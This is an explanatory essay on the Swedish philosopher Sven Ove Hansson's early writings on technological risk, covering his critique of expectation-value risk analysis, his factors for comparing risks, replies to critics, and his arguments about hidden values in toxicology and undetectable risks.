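# Sven Ove Hansson's early writings on risk and how they led to his ethics of risk

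## What was risk analysis when Hansson began to write about it?

Sven Ove Hansson (born 1951) is a Swedish philosopher who works on logic, the theory of values and the ethics of risk. Since the 1980s he has argued that no single number can rank the dangers of different technologies, and that decisions about those dangers are political. He made this case to international readers in two short papers, *Dimensions of Risk* (1989) and *The False Promises of Risk Analysis* (1993). He later built on this criticism to develop a theory of when one person may expose another to danger. His early writings concern nuclear power, hazardous chemicals and exposure at work, and they respond to risk analysis, a discipline that was then about twenty years old.

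### A discipline and its central number

Risk analysis is the applied discipline that estimates and compares the dangers of technologies. It took shape from the late 1960s on, as public concern about new technologies grew. Hansson recounts in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005) that researchers from engineering and from the natural, behavioural and social sciences worked together to study the dangers. Much of the early work dealt with chemicals and nuclear energy, so it drew on toxicology, epidemiology, radiation biology and reactor engineering. Managers and regulators were eager for the results because they had to choose between technologies and wanted figures they could compare.

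The word "risk" was poorly suited to this because people already used it for several things. Suppose that a smoker has a 10% probability of getting lung cancer. Hansson points out that "the risk" can then mean the cancer, the smoking or the 10%. Engineers mostly meant the probability, as when a bridge-builder discusses the risk of collapse. But a probability applies to one specified event and leaves out how bad that event would be. A reactor can fail in many ways, each with its own probability and consequences, so anyone who wanted a figure for the whole plant needed a different measure.

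Risk analysts measured risk by its expectation value, which is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity, usually the number of deaths. A 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 200 people thus counts as 0.01 × 200 = 2 deaths. Expectation values go back to the 17th century, but people began calling them "risk" much later. Hansson writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007) that this usage entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), a 1975 American study of accidents in nuclear power plants by Norman Rasmussen and colleagues. As late as 1983 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, still defined risk as a probability. The expectation value eventually became the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some risk analysts now accept no other.

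Serious reactor accidents have been too rare for analysts to estimate their probability from past experience. Analysts therefore traced the chains of events that could lead to one, estimated the probability of each step and combined the results. If an accident happens only when two safety valves both fail, and each has a 1 in 500 probability of failing in a given year, the calculated probability of an accident that year is 1 in 250,000. (The example is Hansson's, but he mistakenly prints 1 in 25,000.) Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent, and one careless maintenance crew can ruin both valves. Such calculations were popular in the 1970s and 1980s, when Hansson formed his views.

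Expectation values were convenient because they can be added. If an operation carries a 1% probability of an accident that kills five people and a 2% probability of another that kills one, the total is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 expected deaths. An analyst can add up all the accident types considered for a nuclear plant in this way and compare the total with that for a coal plant. Hansson quotes a 1985 sentence by an author named Cohen as typical of this style. Cohen took the worst meltdown that analysts normally considered, with 50,000 deaths and a probability of 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year, and observed that it made up only about two per cent of the average harm to health from reactor accidents. The expectation value of that meltdown is 50,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year.

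Psychologists who studied how lay people judge dangers also measured risk by its expectation value. They called the calculated value the "objective risk" and people's own ratings the "subjective risk", and in the 1970s they often treated the ratings as attempts to estimate the objective risk. A difference between the two then looked like a mistake by the public. Hansson (1987) recalls in *Risker och rationalitet* ("Risks and rationality") that participants in the Swedish debate over nuclear power also calculated the expected number of deaths from each energy source, and that anyone who did not choose the source with the lowest figure was considered unreasonable.

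A total for a group doesn't show how the risk is distributed among its members, so Hansson distinguishes individual risk, the probability that a given person is harmed, from collective risk, the expected number of people harmed in the exposed group. If 200 deep-sea divers each have a 0.1% probability of dying in an operation, the individual risk is 0.1% and the collective risk is 0.2 deaths. If the employer instead sends 20 divers on a job that gives each of them a 1% probability of dying, the collective risk is still 0.2 deaths, but the individual risk is ten times higher.

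The arithmetic comes from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Its standard rule assigns each possible outcome of an act a utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is. The rule multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and recommends the act with the highest total. Many decision theorists take both inputs to be facts about the person deciding, with probabilities as her degrees of belief and utilities as a reflection of her preferences. A regulator who wants a result that doesn't depend on who does the calculation needs a different interpretation. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson calls the risk analysts' version "objectivist expected utility". In this version, probabilities are objective frequencies or propensities (physical tendencies, such as that of a worn valve to stick), and severities are objective quantities,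 such as a count of deaths. He holds that this one model lies behind all the major variants of technological risk analysis. The model also explains the authority that risk analysts could claim. If both inputs are matters of fact, the resulting ranking looks like a matter of fact too, and anyone who disagrees with it seems not to know the facts.

### Critics before 1989

Philosophers had little part in building the discipline, and those who wrote about it mostly attacked it from outside. The American philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and Douglas MacLean both published such criticism in 1985. They objected that risk analysts often presented an assessment as an objective scientific statement even when it included a value judgment about whether a risk was acceptable, which no measurement can settle. Official bodies had also begun to see this problem. In 1983 the US National Research Council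 divided the work into risk assessment, which establishes facts, and risk management, which brings in values.

Sweden had its own discussion of risk, started by nuclear power. In 1980, the year of the national referendum on nuclear power, the logician Dag Prawitz published *Rationalitet och kärnkraft* ("Rationality and nuclear power") in the first issue of the journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*. He left aside the merits of nuclear power and asked what a decision about it must be based on to be rational. Part of his answer, as Hansson later reported it, was a hierarchy of values in which the higher ones have absolute priority. Gains in lower values then cannot compensate for a possible loss of a higher one, even if that loss is improbable. This is incompatible with weighing risks by their expectation value, which makes any loss, however terrible, negligible if its probability is small enough.

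Peter Gärdenfors (1981) reached a related conclusion from an everyday case. People buy insurance even though they know that the premium exceeds their expected loss, because they value security. Gärdenfors thought that economists' attempts to fit this behaviour into classical utility theory had failed. He proposed that a decision theory should take account of expected value and security separately instead of merging them into one measure of utility.

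### From toxicology to philosophy

Hansson came to these questions from work in industrial medicine and chemicals policy. According to his *CV for Sven Ove Hansson* (2016), he took a Bachelor of Medicine at Lund in 1972 and worked from 1975 to 1978 for the Swedish Factory Workers' Union, where he was responsible for industrial medicine and toxicology. He then spent five years at the headquarters of the Social Democrats, began to study philosophy in his spare time, and took a BA at Uppsala in 1981. From 1983 to 1985 he was secretary general of a government committee on the control of hazardous chemicals, whose work led to new legislation and a new agency, the National Chemicals Inspectorate. After a year of writing popular science, he became a full-time graduate student at Uppsala and received his doctorate in theoretical philosophy in 1991.

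During much of this time he also sat on government-appointed boards, including the Products Control Board (1976–1982), the forerunner of the Chemicals Inspectorate, and the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel (1981–1992). By the time the 1989 paper appeared, he had therefore taken part in public decisions about chemicals and nuclear waste for more than ten years, unlike critics who knew risk analysis only from its publications.

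Risk was a small part of Hansson's academic work in those years. His thesis, *Belief Base Dynamics*, is about the logic of how a body of beliefs should change when new information arrives. Of the first 24 peer-reviewed articles listed in his *List of Publications in English* (2016), only the papers of 1989 and 1993 are about risk. Most of the rest deal with logic, preferences, rights and voting.

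His first book on risk grew out of the toxicology. *Acceptabel risk?* ("Acceptable risk?", 1982) deals with exposure limits, the highest concentrations of dangerous substances that the authorities permit at work. The philosopher Nils-Eric Sahlin (1983) summarised its theory in a review. The risk to a worker is the probability, established by experiment, that the substance will harm him, whether the harm is a skin rash or lung cancer. The authorities should reduce this probability to an acceptably low level, and they should do so fairly, without devoting excessive resources to one substance while the danger from another stays high. Sahlin quotes the idea behind the model, that large individual risks do not become acceptable merely because so few people run them that the collective risk, the expected number of deaths, is small. Hansson had therefore rejected the expectation value as a sufficient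 test by 1982, before the criticism by Thomson and MacLean appeared. The book also contains an early version of the complaint about hidden values. Hansson argued that toxicologists who apply the usual tests of statistical significance make a value judgement, because they demand much stronger evidence to call a substance harmful than to call it harmless.

Sahlin was not persuaded. He argued that because money for safety is limited, society has to put values on injuries, in money if necessary, and spend where the expected harm is greatest. He imagined a substance A that irritates the eyes and a substance B that causes cancer. As he read Hansson's model, it would lower the limit for A to that for B, although he thought the limit for B should always be much lower. He also asked how to weigh a fairly low risk in the petrochemical industry against the risks bus drivers face, and found no answer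 in the book.

In his reply, *Replik om riskvärdering* (1983), Hansson accused Sahlin of confusing the permitted concentration of a substance with the probability of harm at that concentration. Once this confusion is removed, the view Sahlin attributed to him becomes that if one person in 50 gets irritated eyes at the limit for A, and one in 100 gets cancer at the limit for B, it is more urgent to lower the limit for A. Hansson called this absurd. He had written in the book that some limits might for the time being fail to protect against mild irritation, because more serious effects had to be dealt with first.

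The reply deals with the example but not with Sahlin's larger demand. Putting cancer before sore eyes already ranks harms by severity, and the reply gives no method for ranking harms that are closer in severity or whose prevention is funded from the same budget. Four years later, Hansson answered in effect that no uniquely rational method exists.

### The early writings in order

The 1989 paper was thus not Hansson's first work on risk, nor even his first in English. These are the main texts up to 1993:

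- 1982: *Acceptabel risk?*, the book on exposure limits at work.
- 1987: *Risker och rationalitet*, an article in *Filosofisk tidskrift* on what rationality can require of people who compare risks.
- 1987: *Risk Decisions and Nuclear Waste*, number 19 in the report series of the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel, on which Hansson then sat.
- 1989: *Dimensions of Risk*, six pages in the journal *Risk Analysis*, in which he presents eight factors that matter when people compare risks.
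- 1991: "Problems with the expectation value paradigm", a paper in the proceedings of a symposium on hazardous waste in Stockholm.
- 1993: *The False Promises of Risk Analysis*, eleven pages in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, in which he names four conditions that risk analysis would have to satisfy to give objective guidance, and finds that it satisfies none.

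## Why did Hansson hold that risk cannot be reduced to one number?

Hansson concluded from the eight factors in *Dimensions of Risk* (1989) that decisions about risk are part of the general political process. He also wanted experts' assessments to show how complex a risk is instead of reducing it to one figure. He had reached much the same conclusions two years earlier in *Risker och rationalitet*, using six factors, with examples and answers to likely objections.

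People who compare risks have to choose a method, and in the Swedish article Hansson names six points on which their methods can differ.

### The six factors of 1987

People have to weigh different kinds of harm, such as deaths, illnesses and damage to the environment. Someone deciding on pesticides can concentrate on removing the products that harm animals and nature, or on protecting the workers who handle them. Hansson observes that environmental groups and the farm workers' union had set different priorities. They could have agreed on every figure for every product and still disagreed about which to ban first.

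People also differ in how much weight they give to whether a risk is voluntary. Hansson treats voluntariness as a matter of degree and ranks five examples from most to least voluntary: contaminants in one brand of cigarettes, the harmful substances in all tobacco smoke, air pollution at work, pollution in city air, and pollution in all outdoor air. A smoker can easily change brands, but nobody can choose to breathe different air altogether.

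The difference between individual and collective risk gives Hansson his clearest example. Suppose that an industrial process exposes 50,000 people to a yearly death risk of 1 in 100,000 each, and that another process exposes a single person to a 50% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is the same:

- 50,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.5
- 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Hansson thinks that most people would in practice accept the first process and very few would accept the second. But individual risk can't be the only test either. During repairs at a nuclear power plant, the operator can keep each worker's risk low by hiring many workers who each spend only a few minutes in the irradiated zone. This can often replace technical protection, but it raises the collective risk considerably, and Hansson doubts that people would accept an unlimited increase. He concludes that both kinds of risk matter and that there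 are many ways to balance them.

Improbable catastrophes raise a similar problem. A one in a million probability that a million people die has an expectation value of one death, and so does a one in ten thousand probability that ten thousand people die. Hansson finds it far from obvious that the two are equally serious. One can reasonably take the larger catastrophe more seriously, however improbable it is, and he cites Prawitz's hierarchy of values as an argument for this.

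Gaps in knowledge cause a different difficulty, because nobody can calculate an expectation value without a probability. Hansson asks how to compare a chemical that will kill an estimated one in 100,000 of the workers who handle it with a chemical whose health effects are completely unknown. Swedish authorities were inconsistent, taking gaps in knowledge fairly seriously with new chemicals but less so with those already in use. Most of the chemicals in use had hardly been studied, yet their possible danger seemed to count for little against the cost of giving them up.

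The remaining factor is time. Decisions about the climate, the ozone layer and the extinction of species affect living conditions for hundreds of thousands of years, so people who compare risks have to decide how much a distant harm counts. Most of the literature dealt with discounting, which means counting a harm for less the later it occurs. The term comes from banking: anyone who wants 1,000 kronor in the bank in ten years can deposit a smaller sum today. The philosopher Bengt Hansson pointed out in a 1983 report for the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel that this analogy is no argument for discounting risks. He offered three other reasons for treating later harms as less serious:

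- Technology may improve. A case of cancer in 100 years may be less serious than one today because doctors will be better able to cure it.
- Humanity may not survive. If each generation has even a small probability of wiping out humanity, a harm in the distant future will probably have no victims. With a probability of 1 in 1,000 per generation, for example, the chance that humanity survives 4,000 generations, or about 100,000 years, is only 2%.
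- People find a harm less frightening if it is a long way off.

Sven Ove Hansson replied with three reasons for treating later harms as more serious, which he thought the theoretical literature had neglected:

- Technology may decline. People may lose knowledge or run short of natural resources, and then be unable to solve problems that they can solve today.
- Politics may change. A future government may neglect the supervision of a store of highly radioactive waste.
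- Values may change. His own generation took risks to health and the environment more seriously than earlier generations had, and later ones may be stricter still. This is a reason not to expose them to risks that people today would accept for themselves.

Not all of these reasons count against expectation values. An analyst can allow for better medicine, lost knowledge, neglected waste stores or the possible extinction of humanity by changing the estimated severity or probability of the harm. Such estimates would be very uncertain over 100,000 years, but they are still estimates of fact. Changing values are harder to allow for because the analyst must first decide whether to judge a future harm by today's standards or by those of its victims. The examples of individual risk and catastrophe are stronger evidence for Hansson's view, because people disagree about them even though the probabilities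 and numbers of deaths are given.

### From the factors to politics

Hansson's argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who compares risks has to decide how much weight to give to each factor.
2. More than one way of weighing the factors is rational, in the sense that it is compatible with logic and reason.
3. The choice between these ways depends on values, including basic ethical values.
4. In a democracy, citizens make such choices through the political process, where everyone should have an equal say.
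5. Decisions about risk therefore belong to general politics.

In the Swedish debate on energy, this meant that people who chose different sources could all have reasoned well, because the risks of those sources are partly of different kinds and no comparison between them is valid for everyone. Hansson accepts that preferring the source with the fewest expected deaths can be rational, but he denies that it is the only rational choice.

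A defender of risk analysis would dispute the second step. Hansson's examples show that most people do not rank risks by expectation value, but they could be wrong. The risk analyst Cohen, whose calculation about reactor meltdowns Hansson often quotes, wrote in 2003 that the only meaningful way to evaluate a technology's risks was to calculate expectation values. Hansson (2010) reports this in the essay collection *Etiska och filosofiska perspektiv på kärnavfallsfrågan* ("Ethical and philosophical perspectives on the nuclear waste issue"), where he also agrees that a measure of risk should reflect both probability and severity. But many measures would do this, and analysts have used only one.

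An analyst could easily construct another measure by squaring the number of deaths before multiplying it by the probability. The one in a million chance of a million deaths then scores 1,000,000, and the one in ten thousand chance of ten thousand deaths scores 10,000. The risk of the larger catastrophe now counts as a hundred times worse, although the probabilities and numbers of deaths are the same as before. Mathematics doesn't determine which measure is right. A defender of expectation values could argue that a death is equally bad however many other people die in the same accident. This argument is respectable, but it is an ethical one, so it supports Hansson's claim that the choice of measure depends on values.

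Persson (2003), writing in *Filosofisk tidskrift*, notes that even counting all deaths equally involves a valuation, as does measuring lost life expectancy, which gives more weight to the young. He sees no reason to call one of these measures objective and the other subjective. He also considers the reply that there are several different risks, and that an assessment is objective as long as the analyst states clearly which of them it concerns. Each figure may then be objective, but someone still has to decide which one matters most to produce a single ranking.

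Hansson also argued that some harms cannot be meaningfully expressed as a number. Almost any political decision can be described as an attempt to avoid unwanted events, including cultural impoverishment, social exclusion and growing tension between social classes. In 1987 Hansson objected that models for evaluating risk include the factors that are easier to measure, such as expected deaths and economic losses, and leave out the rest, so choosing a model also means choosing to ignore what it omits. He saw a danger that public policy would become technocratic, with experts treating a choice between values as a calculation. He repeated the passage almost word for word in a talk, *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), and added that political decisions on controversial issues usually involve bargaining and compromise, which have no place in an expert's analysis.

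### Could explicit weights restore a single number?

A risk analyst might accept all six factors and still want one number. The analyst can give each factor a weight, publish the weights and add up the results. Lathrop followed this strategy in *Evaluating Technological Risk* (1981). He discussed factors including equity, people's degree of control and the possibility of catastrophe, and then how to incorporate such factors into a "risk evaluation function".

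Hansson considered a modest version of this proposal, in which each participant in a debate may choose a model but must describe it precisely in advance. He thought even this was unreasonable, because decisions about risk are so complicated, and so closely connected with other decisions, that nobody can list beforehand everything that might affect their judgement. Anyone who holds to a model in every case has to leave out important factors that are hard to specify.

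This is a good reply to anyone who wants a permanent formula for all risks. It is weaker against a formula for one decision, such as the choice between two sites for a waste store, if elected politicians set the weights after a public debate and can revise them when someone notices an omission. The formula would produce a single number, but the politicians would already have made the contested choices when they set the weights, so the number would depend on a political decision and could not replace one. The objection is therefore stronger against Hansson's claim that risk has too many dimensions for one scale than against his conclusion about politics.

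Experts can also report the dimensions separately. In *Risk is more than just a number*, the Health Council of the Netherlands (1996) combined several attributes of a risk in a "risk profile" and discussed how to test the profile against standards. This is close to what Hansson had asked of experts in 1989, and it shows that an official body could set limits without a single figure.

### Does anything go without a fixed model?

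If there are many rational ways to compare risks, it may seem that nobody can criticise anyone else's comparison. Hansson answered that rationality still makes demands on people who discuss risks, but that the demands are the same as in any other public question. They concern how people argue. He listed six:

1. Take other people's arguments seriously, and accept a sound argument whoever puts it forward.
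2. Present your own arguments so clearly, and if necessary in such detail, that others can check how you reached your conclusions.
3. Use important words consistently and with well-defined meanings.
4. Do not knowingly make contradictory claims.
5. Adjust your claims when others show that they contain contradictions.
6. Base your judgements of particular cases on general principles as far as possible, and accept the logical consequences of those principles.

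Hansson regarded these requirements as stricter versions of what people already expect in everyday conversation, where they tire of anyone who won't explain what he means or answer an argument. Logical ability isn't enough to meet them. He had seen highly gifted people fail to communicate because they made too little effort to follow each other's thinking.

The six demands can expose an inconsistent or evasive position, but two people who satisfy all of them may still weigh catastrophes differently. Suppose a man opposes nuclear power because he thinks no benefit can justify even a tiny probability of thousands of deaths. By the sixth demand, he has to say whether he also opposes large dams, which can burst and drown thousands of people. If he doesn't, he must find a relevant difference or change his principle. If he opposes both, the six demands provide no further objection to his position.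 Hansson accepts that such disagreements can remain, and leaves them to democratic decision.

The six demands imply that decisions about risk should rest primarily on the judgements people reach after thinking about their experiences of risk and hearing criticism from others, rather than on unreflective experiences. Politicians should therefore not simply add up people's fears. But Hansson also insisted that decision-makers must take public worry into account, and he thought it undesirable for a narrow majority to permit a risk that seriously worries a large minority. These views are compatible if worry is a reason to look for a compromise and not a measure of how dangerous something is. Politicians must still find a difficult balance between populism and dogmatism, and Hansson offered no rule for finding it.

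### Reasons and perceptions

Several of Hansson's factors resemble characteristics that psychologists had studied since the 1970s. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants rated each item on nine seven-point scales, including how voluntary the risk was, how soon death or injury would follow, how well scientists understood the risk, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the method and repeats the study.

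Many of the ratings were correlated, so the psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many measurements. They found two dimensions. "Dread risk" covered dangers that seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and "unknown risk" covered those that seemed new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. Goszczynska, Tyszka and Slovic (1990), in *Risk Perception in Poland*, found essentially the same two dimensions among 140 Poles, even after adding hazards such as social tensions and shortages of basic goods. When Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans online in 2013, the ranking of the 30 items had hardly changed since 1978. Participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill far more people.

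Such results explain why people's ratings depart from the expected number of deaths, but they don't show whether the departure is justified. An analyst can read them as a list of public errors. *Risk perception and risk management* (1989) takes a more sympathetic view and recommends that managers look for policies that reflect the public's concerns. Hansson instead presented his factors as considerations that a person can put forward in an argument and defend against criticism. So he gave arguments on both sides about future harms, where a psychologist would have measured how much people worry about them.

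Hansson didn't always keep to this in the 1987 article. On voluntariness, he said only that people generally regard involuntary risks as more serious, which is a finding about perception. He came closer to giving a reason in *Seven Myths of Risk*, where he argued that it makes a great difference whether I risk my own life or someone else's to earn a fortune for myself. Risks, he said, are things that people take, run or impose on each other, so consent and fairness should influence how we judge them. He thought the public was right to raise these issues, and that risk analysts should learn to deal with them instead of complaining that people don't understand probability.

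If voluntariness is a reason, however, it can be argued against. The Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe (1997), in *Teknikbeslut och ofrivilliga risker* ("Technology decisions and involuntary risks"), named Hansson's article among the works that treat involuntary risks as less acceptable. He imagined that the people who live at by far the safest site for a nuclear waste store refuse to have it there. Building the store there anyway would impose a risk they don't want, but it would also spare them a less safe store elsewhere, which they don't want either. Munthe thought such cases gave good reason to reject an absolute ban on involuntary risks. He also denied that involuntariness is in itself an extra reason against a decision, although he allowed that decision-makers should generally take it into account. A survey could not settle this dispute, because Munthe and Hansson could agree completely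 about how people rate involuntary risks and still disagree about whether involuntariness is itself a reason.

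## What did risk analysis promise, and why did Hansson say it could not deliver?

In 1993 Hansson turned from the comparison of particular risks to the authority of risk analysis itself. In the abstract of *The false promises of risk analysis*, he writes that risk analysis promises objective guidance on some of the most controversial issues in high-technology societies. He discusses four conditions it must meet to keep this promise and concludes that it meets none. He adds that risk analysts neglect many of the factors that should influence decisions about which risks to accept, because they try to turn political issues into technocratic calculations. The paper also includes tentative guidelines for numerical decision support that would encourage democratic decisions instead of evading them.

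Hansson later cited the paper for his claim that all the major variants of risk analysis rest on objectivist expected utility, which treats probabilities and severities as matters of fact. The promise therefore depends on the assumptions that expected harm is the right thing to minimise, that analysts know the probabilities, and that experts' findings are free of controversial values. Hansson questions each assumption in his other writings, though these assumptions may not match the four conditions of 1993.

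### Fewer deaths in the long run

The usual argument for minimising expected deaths is that this is a fairly safe way to minimise actual deaths in the long run. In *Decision Theory*, a text for students on a risk analysis course at Uppsala, Hansson (1994) gives the example of a region that can expect 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance variations largely cancel out. If the calculations are correct, politicians therefore know in advance that about 100 more people will die each year without the law.

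They would not know this in a single decision about a rare event. Suppose one option has a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills 50 people, and another has a 0.1 probability of an accident that kills one. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.05 and 0.1. Most probably nobody will die whichever option they choose, but the option with the lower expectation value could still kill 50 people. Hansson concludes that there is no compelling reason to go by the expectation value if this choice is taken in isolation.

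It can take many choices for chance to even out. If an authority faces this choice 100 times and always picks the option with the lower expectation value, it can expect 5 deaths instead of 10, but it also has a probability of almost 10% of at least one accident that kills 50. Over 10,000 independent choices, the expected totals are 500 and 1,000 deaths, and the probability that the authority has saved lives is above 99%.

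Hansson accepts that an authority can use this by making one decision about a whole group of cases. In 1994 he thought there was a strong case for regulating chemicals this way. He repeated the argument in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), but his example was now safety equipment in cars, and he wrote only of "a case". Cars suit the argument better because crashes are frequent and well recorded.

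The larger the group of decisions, the larger the accidents that can average out, but Hansson sees two limits. The practical limit is that nobody can handle every decision at once, so someone has to divide them into groups, and how they are divided can affect the result. For example, protecting workers from radiation may get a higher priority if officials group it with other radiation issues than if they group it with other workplace problems. The absolute limit is that some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are too large to average out even if every human decision followed the rule.

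The long-run argument, taken to its conclusion, supports one standard for the whole of society. Analysts would calculate the risks in breast cancer screening, workplaces, railways and chemicals, and spend money wherever it reduced the total risk most. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson calls this the "technocratic dream" and considers it incompatible with democratic decision-making. Traffic safety is tied to town planning, and workplace safety to labour law, so politicians can't make decisions about the risks in a sector separately from its other concerns.

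Hansson doesn't discuss how different standards can result in fewer lives saved. If saving a life costs 10 million kronor on the railways and 1 million through screening, moving 10 million from railways to screening saves nine more lives. Sahlin had made much the same point against Hansson in 1983, and it remains the best reason for a common standard.

Decision theorists also defend expected utility without the long-run argument, by deriving the rule from axioms about consistent preferences, which apply to single choices too. But under these axioms each person may decide how much worse 50 deaths are than one, so they do not support the objectivist version, in which 50 deaths are always exactly 50 times as bad. Hansson adds that even where the long-run argument works, a rational person may reject its conclusion out of fairness to an individual who would bear a very high risk.

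### Where the probabilities come from

Analysts know some probabilities from experience, such as the death rate among people heavily exposed to asbestos. For most chemicals they have only indirect evidence, from other species, at different doses and often by a different route of exposure. They also have to estimate the failure rates of many technical components from very little data.

Hansson's 1994 text reviews experiments on how good such estimates are. People are well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the statements they consider 90% probable turn out to be true. Weather forecasters and bookmakers do well in their own fields, but physicians are too confident in their diagnoses, and geotechnical engineers were too confident about the strength of a clay foundation. When Fischhoff and MacGregor asked people to predict events, the share of correct predictions rose only from 50% to 75% as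 confidence rose from 50% to 100%. Hansson notes that some of the overconfidence in quiz experiments may come from how researchers selected the questions.

Overconfidence is especially serious in a calculation with many steps. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave a range of failure rates at each level of its analysis. If experts make every range too narrow, the errors compound instead of cancelling out.

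In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), Hansson uses the term "tuxedo syndrome" for the habit of treating decisions about technology like bets at a roulette table, where the gambler can calculate every probability. He thinks these decisions are more like entering an unexplored jungle. An explorer knows there are tigers but not how likely they are to attack, and there may be dangerous species nobody has heard of. Tracing the chains of events that could lead to an accident is still an efficient way to find weaknesses in a reactor, but it can't give the reactor's total risk, because nobody can list every way an accident might happen.

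Despite this criticism, Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, calls probabilistic risk analysis a useful tool that needs other methods beside it. He argues that engineers manage uncertainty better with safety factors and multiple barriers. For example, a beam built to carry three times its expected load has a margin against errors that its designer never thought of.

### Cohen's defence of expected deaths

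There is a good case for Bernard Cohen's view that only expected harm to health gives a meaningful comparison of technologies. People need electricity, every way of producing it harms someone, and without a common measure of harm, whichever accident is easiest to imagine can easily sway the comparison.

Cohen, for example, calculated in 1985 that the worst meltdown accounts for only about 2% of the expected harm from reactor accidents. If he was right, making that meltdown impossible would prevent less harm than reducing the harm from all other accidents by a tenth. People who debated only the worst case would miss this.

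Comparing energy sources also meets Hansson's own requirement that the risks belong to options in the same decision, since coal and nuclear power are alternatives to each other. Analysts often ignored this requirement and told people to accept a technology because its risk was smaller than that of being struck by lightning, although nobody chooses between the technology and lightning. Similarly, accepting pesticide residues does not remove the natural carcinogens in food. Hansson remarks that we would all be dead if we accepted every new risk that is smaller than one we already live with.

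The weakness in Cohen's calculation is that experience can't confirm the meltdown's probability of 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year. Even with 1,000 reactors, such a meltdown would happen on average once in 100,000 years. If the true probability were a hundred times higher, the meltdown would contribute about twice as much expected harm as all the other accidents together. Comparing reactors with coal is also difficult because deaths from air pollution are frequent enough to average out, but deaths from large reactor accidents are not. Expected deaths are a sensible part of the comparison, but Cohen's claim that nothing else is meaningful needs both reliable probabilities and an ethical argument for counting deaths in this way.

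### Values in the experts' findings

In *Risker och rationalitet* (1987), Hansson proposed that experts should judge the facts, because they have the relevant training, and that citizens should decide what to do about them. He knew that this would be hard in practice. Toxicologists have to make a long series of judgements to work out from test results how a substance affects people, and values enter into each one, for instance in how much evidence they require. If they tried to leave the values out, they would have to replace their definite figures with a range of possibilities too wide to base a decision on.

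Hansson's solution was to make the values explicit, so that the people who commission the assessment can accept or change them. No reorganisation of the authorities could do this once and for all. He cited the philosopher Paul Feyerabend as someone who rejected even the attempt to separate facts from values. Hansson replied that being unable to do something completely is no reason not to do it as far as possible.

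His main example of a hidden value is the test of statistical significance, which he also used in his 1982 book. Researchers can err by reporting an effect that doesn't exist or by missing one that does. The usual test strictly limits false alarms but sets no limit on missed effects.

Suppose that 1% of people normally get leukaemia and that a chemical raises this to 1.5%. Researchers study 1,000 exposed workers and, by the usual convention, report an effect only if chance alone would produce so many cases less than 5% of the time. Here that means at least 16 cases. A harmless chemical has a probability of less than 5% of being wrongly reported as dangerous. The harmful one leads to 15 cases on average, so the researchers will miss it about 57% of the time. An authority that reads "no significant effect" as "harmless" accepts this imbalance, usually without discussing it. (The leukaemia figures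 are Hansson's. He took the increase to be clearly detectable among 1,000 people, but that would need a larger group, such as 3,000.)

Hansson objects to using science's strict standards of proof to decide whether to protect people. He wants scientists to keep those standards within science, where they stop researchers from pursuing every false lead. As an example, he imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks whether they may pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no, because a mistake would now kill him, even though the evidence is the same.

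For the same reason, Hansson wants policymakers to be able to act on scientific data that hasn't yet reached the textbooks. Scientists would judge the quality of the evidence as carefully as usual, but the amount needed for action would depend on what was at stake. He answers the charge that such precaution is unscientific by arguing that no rule for decisions follows from science alone, including the rule that authorities should wait for full scientific proof.

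Hansson acknowledges that the proposal to lower the standard of proof cannot be applied consistently. Toxicologists rely on biology and biochemistry, where researchers have applied the ordinary standards of proof for generations, and reassessing this whole body of knowledge is beyond human capacity. Authorities can therefore make only partial adjustments.

### Risks too small to detect

A stricter search for dangers would still miss many of them. Hansson imagines another chemical, which raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. It causes five extra cases, as many as the leukaemia chemical, but chance alone would produce 105 or more cases about a third of the time.

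As a rule of thumb, epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is at least a tenth of the normal rate. The lifetime risk of the more common fatal diseases is around 10%, so a substance could kill one exposed person in 100 without anyone being able to detect it. Yet people who propose a level below which a risk of death is of no concern usually choose 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and rarely anything above 1 in 10,000. The smallest detectable risks are therefore 100 to 10,000 times larger than the risks people commonly accept, a difference Hansson calls an "ethical gap".

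Regulators can use a safety factor when the risk they accept is too small for studies to detect. If they accept a risk of 1 in 100,000 and studies can detect only risks of 1 in 100 or higher, they need a factor of 1,000. Dividing the permitted dose by 1,000 will reduce the risk enough if risk falls in proportion to dose, but studies of low doses may be unable to test that assumption.

In 1996 the Health Physics Society, an organisation of radiation protection specialists, recommended against numerical risk estimates for people who receive less than 5 rem of radiation in one year or 10 rem in a lifetime above the natural background. It considered zero health effects the most likely outcome at such doses. Hansson calls this position untenable, because an undetectable risk can be much larger than most people realise. His argument means that a lack of observed deaths is weak evidence of safety,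 though it doesn't establish that low doses kill anyone. Deciding whether to act on such evidence requires a value judgement.

### Did Hansson's verdict soften?

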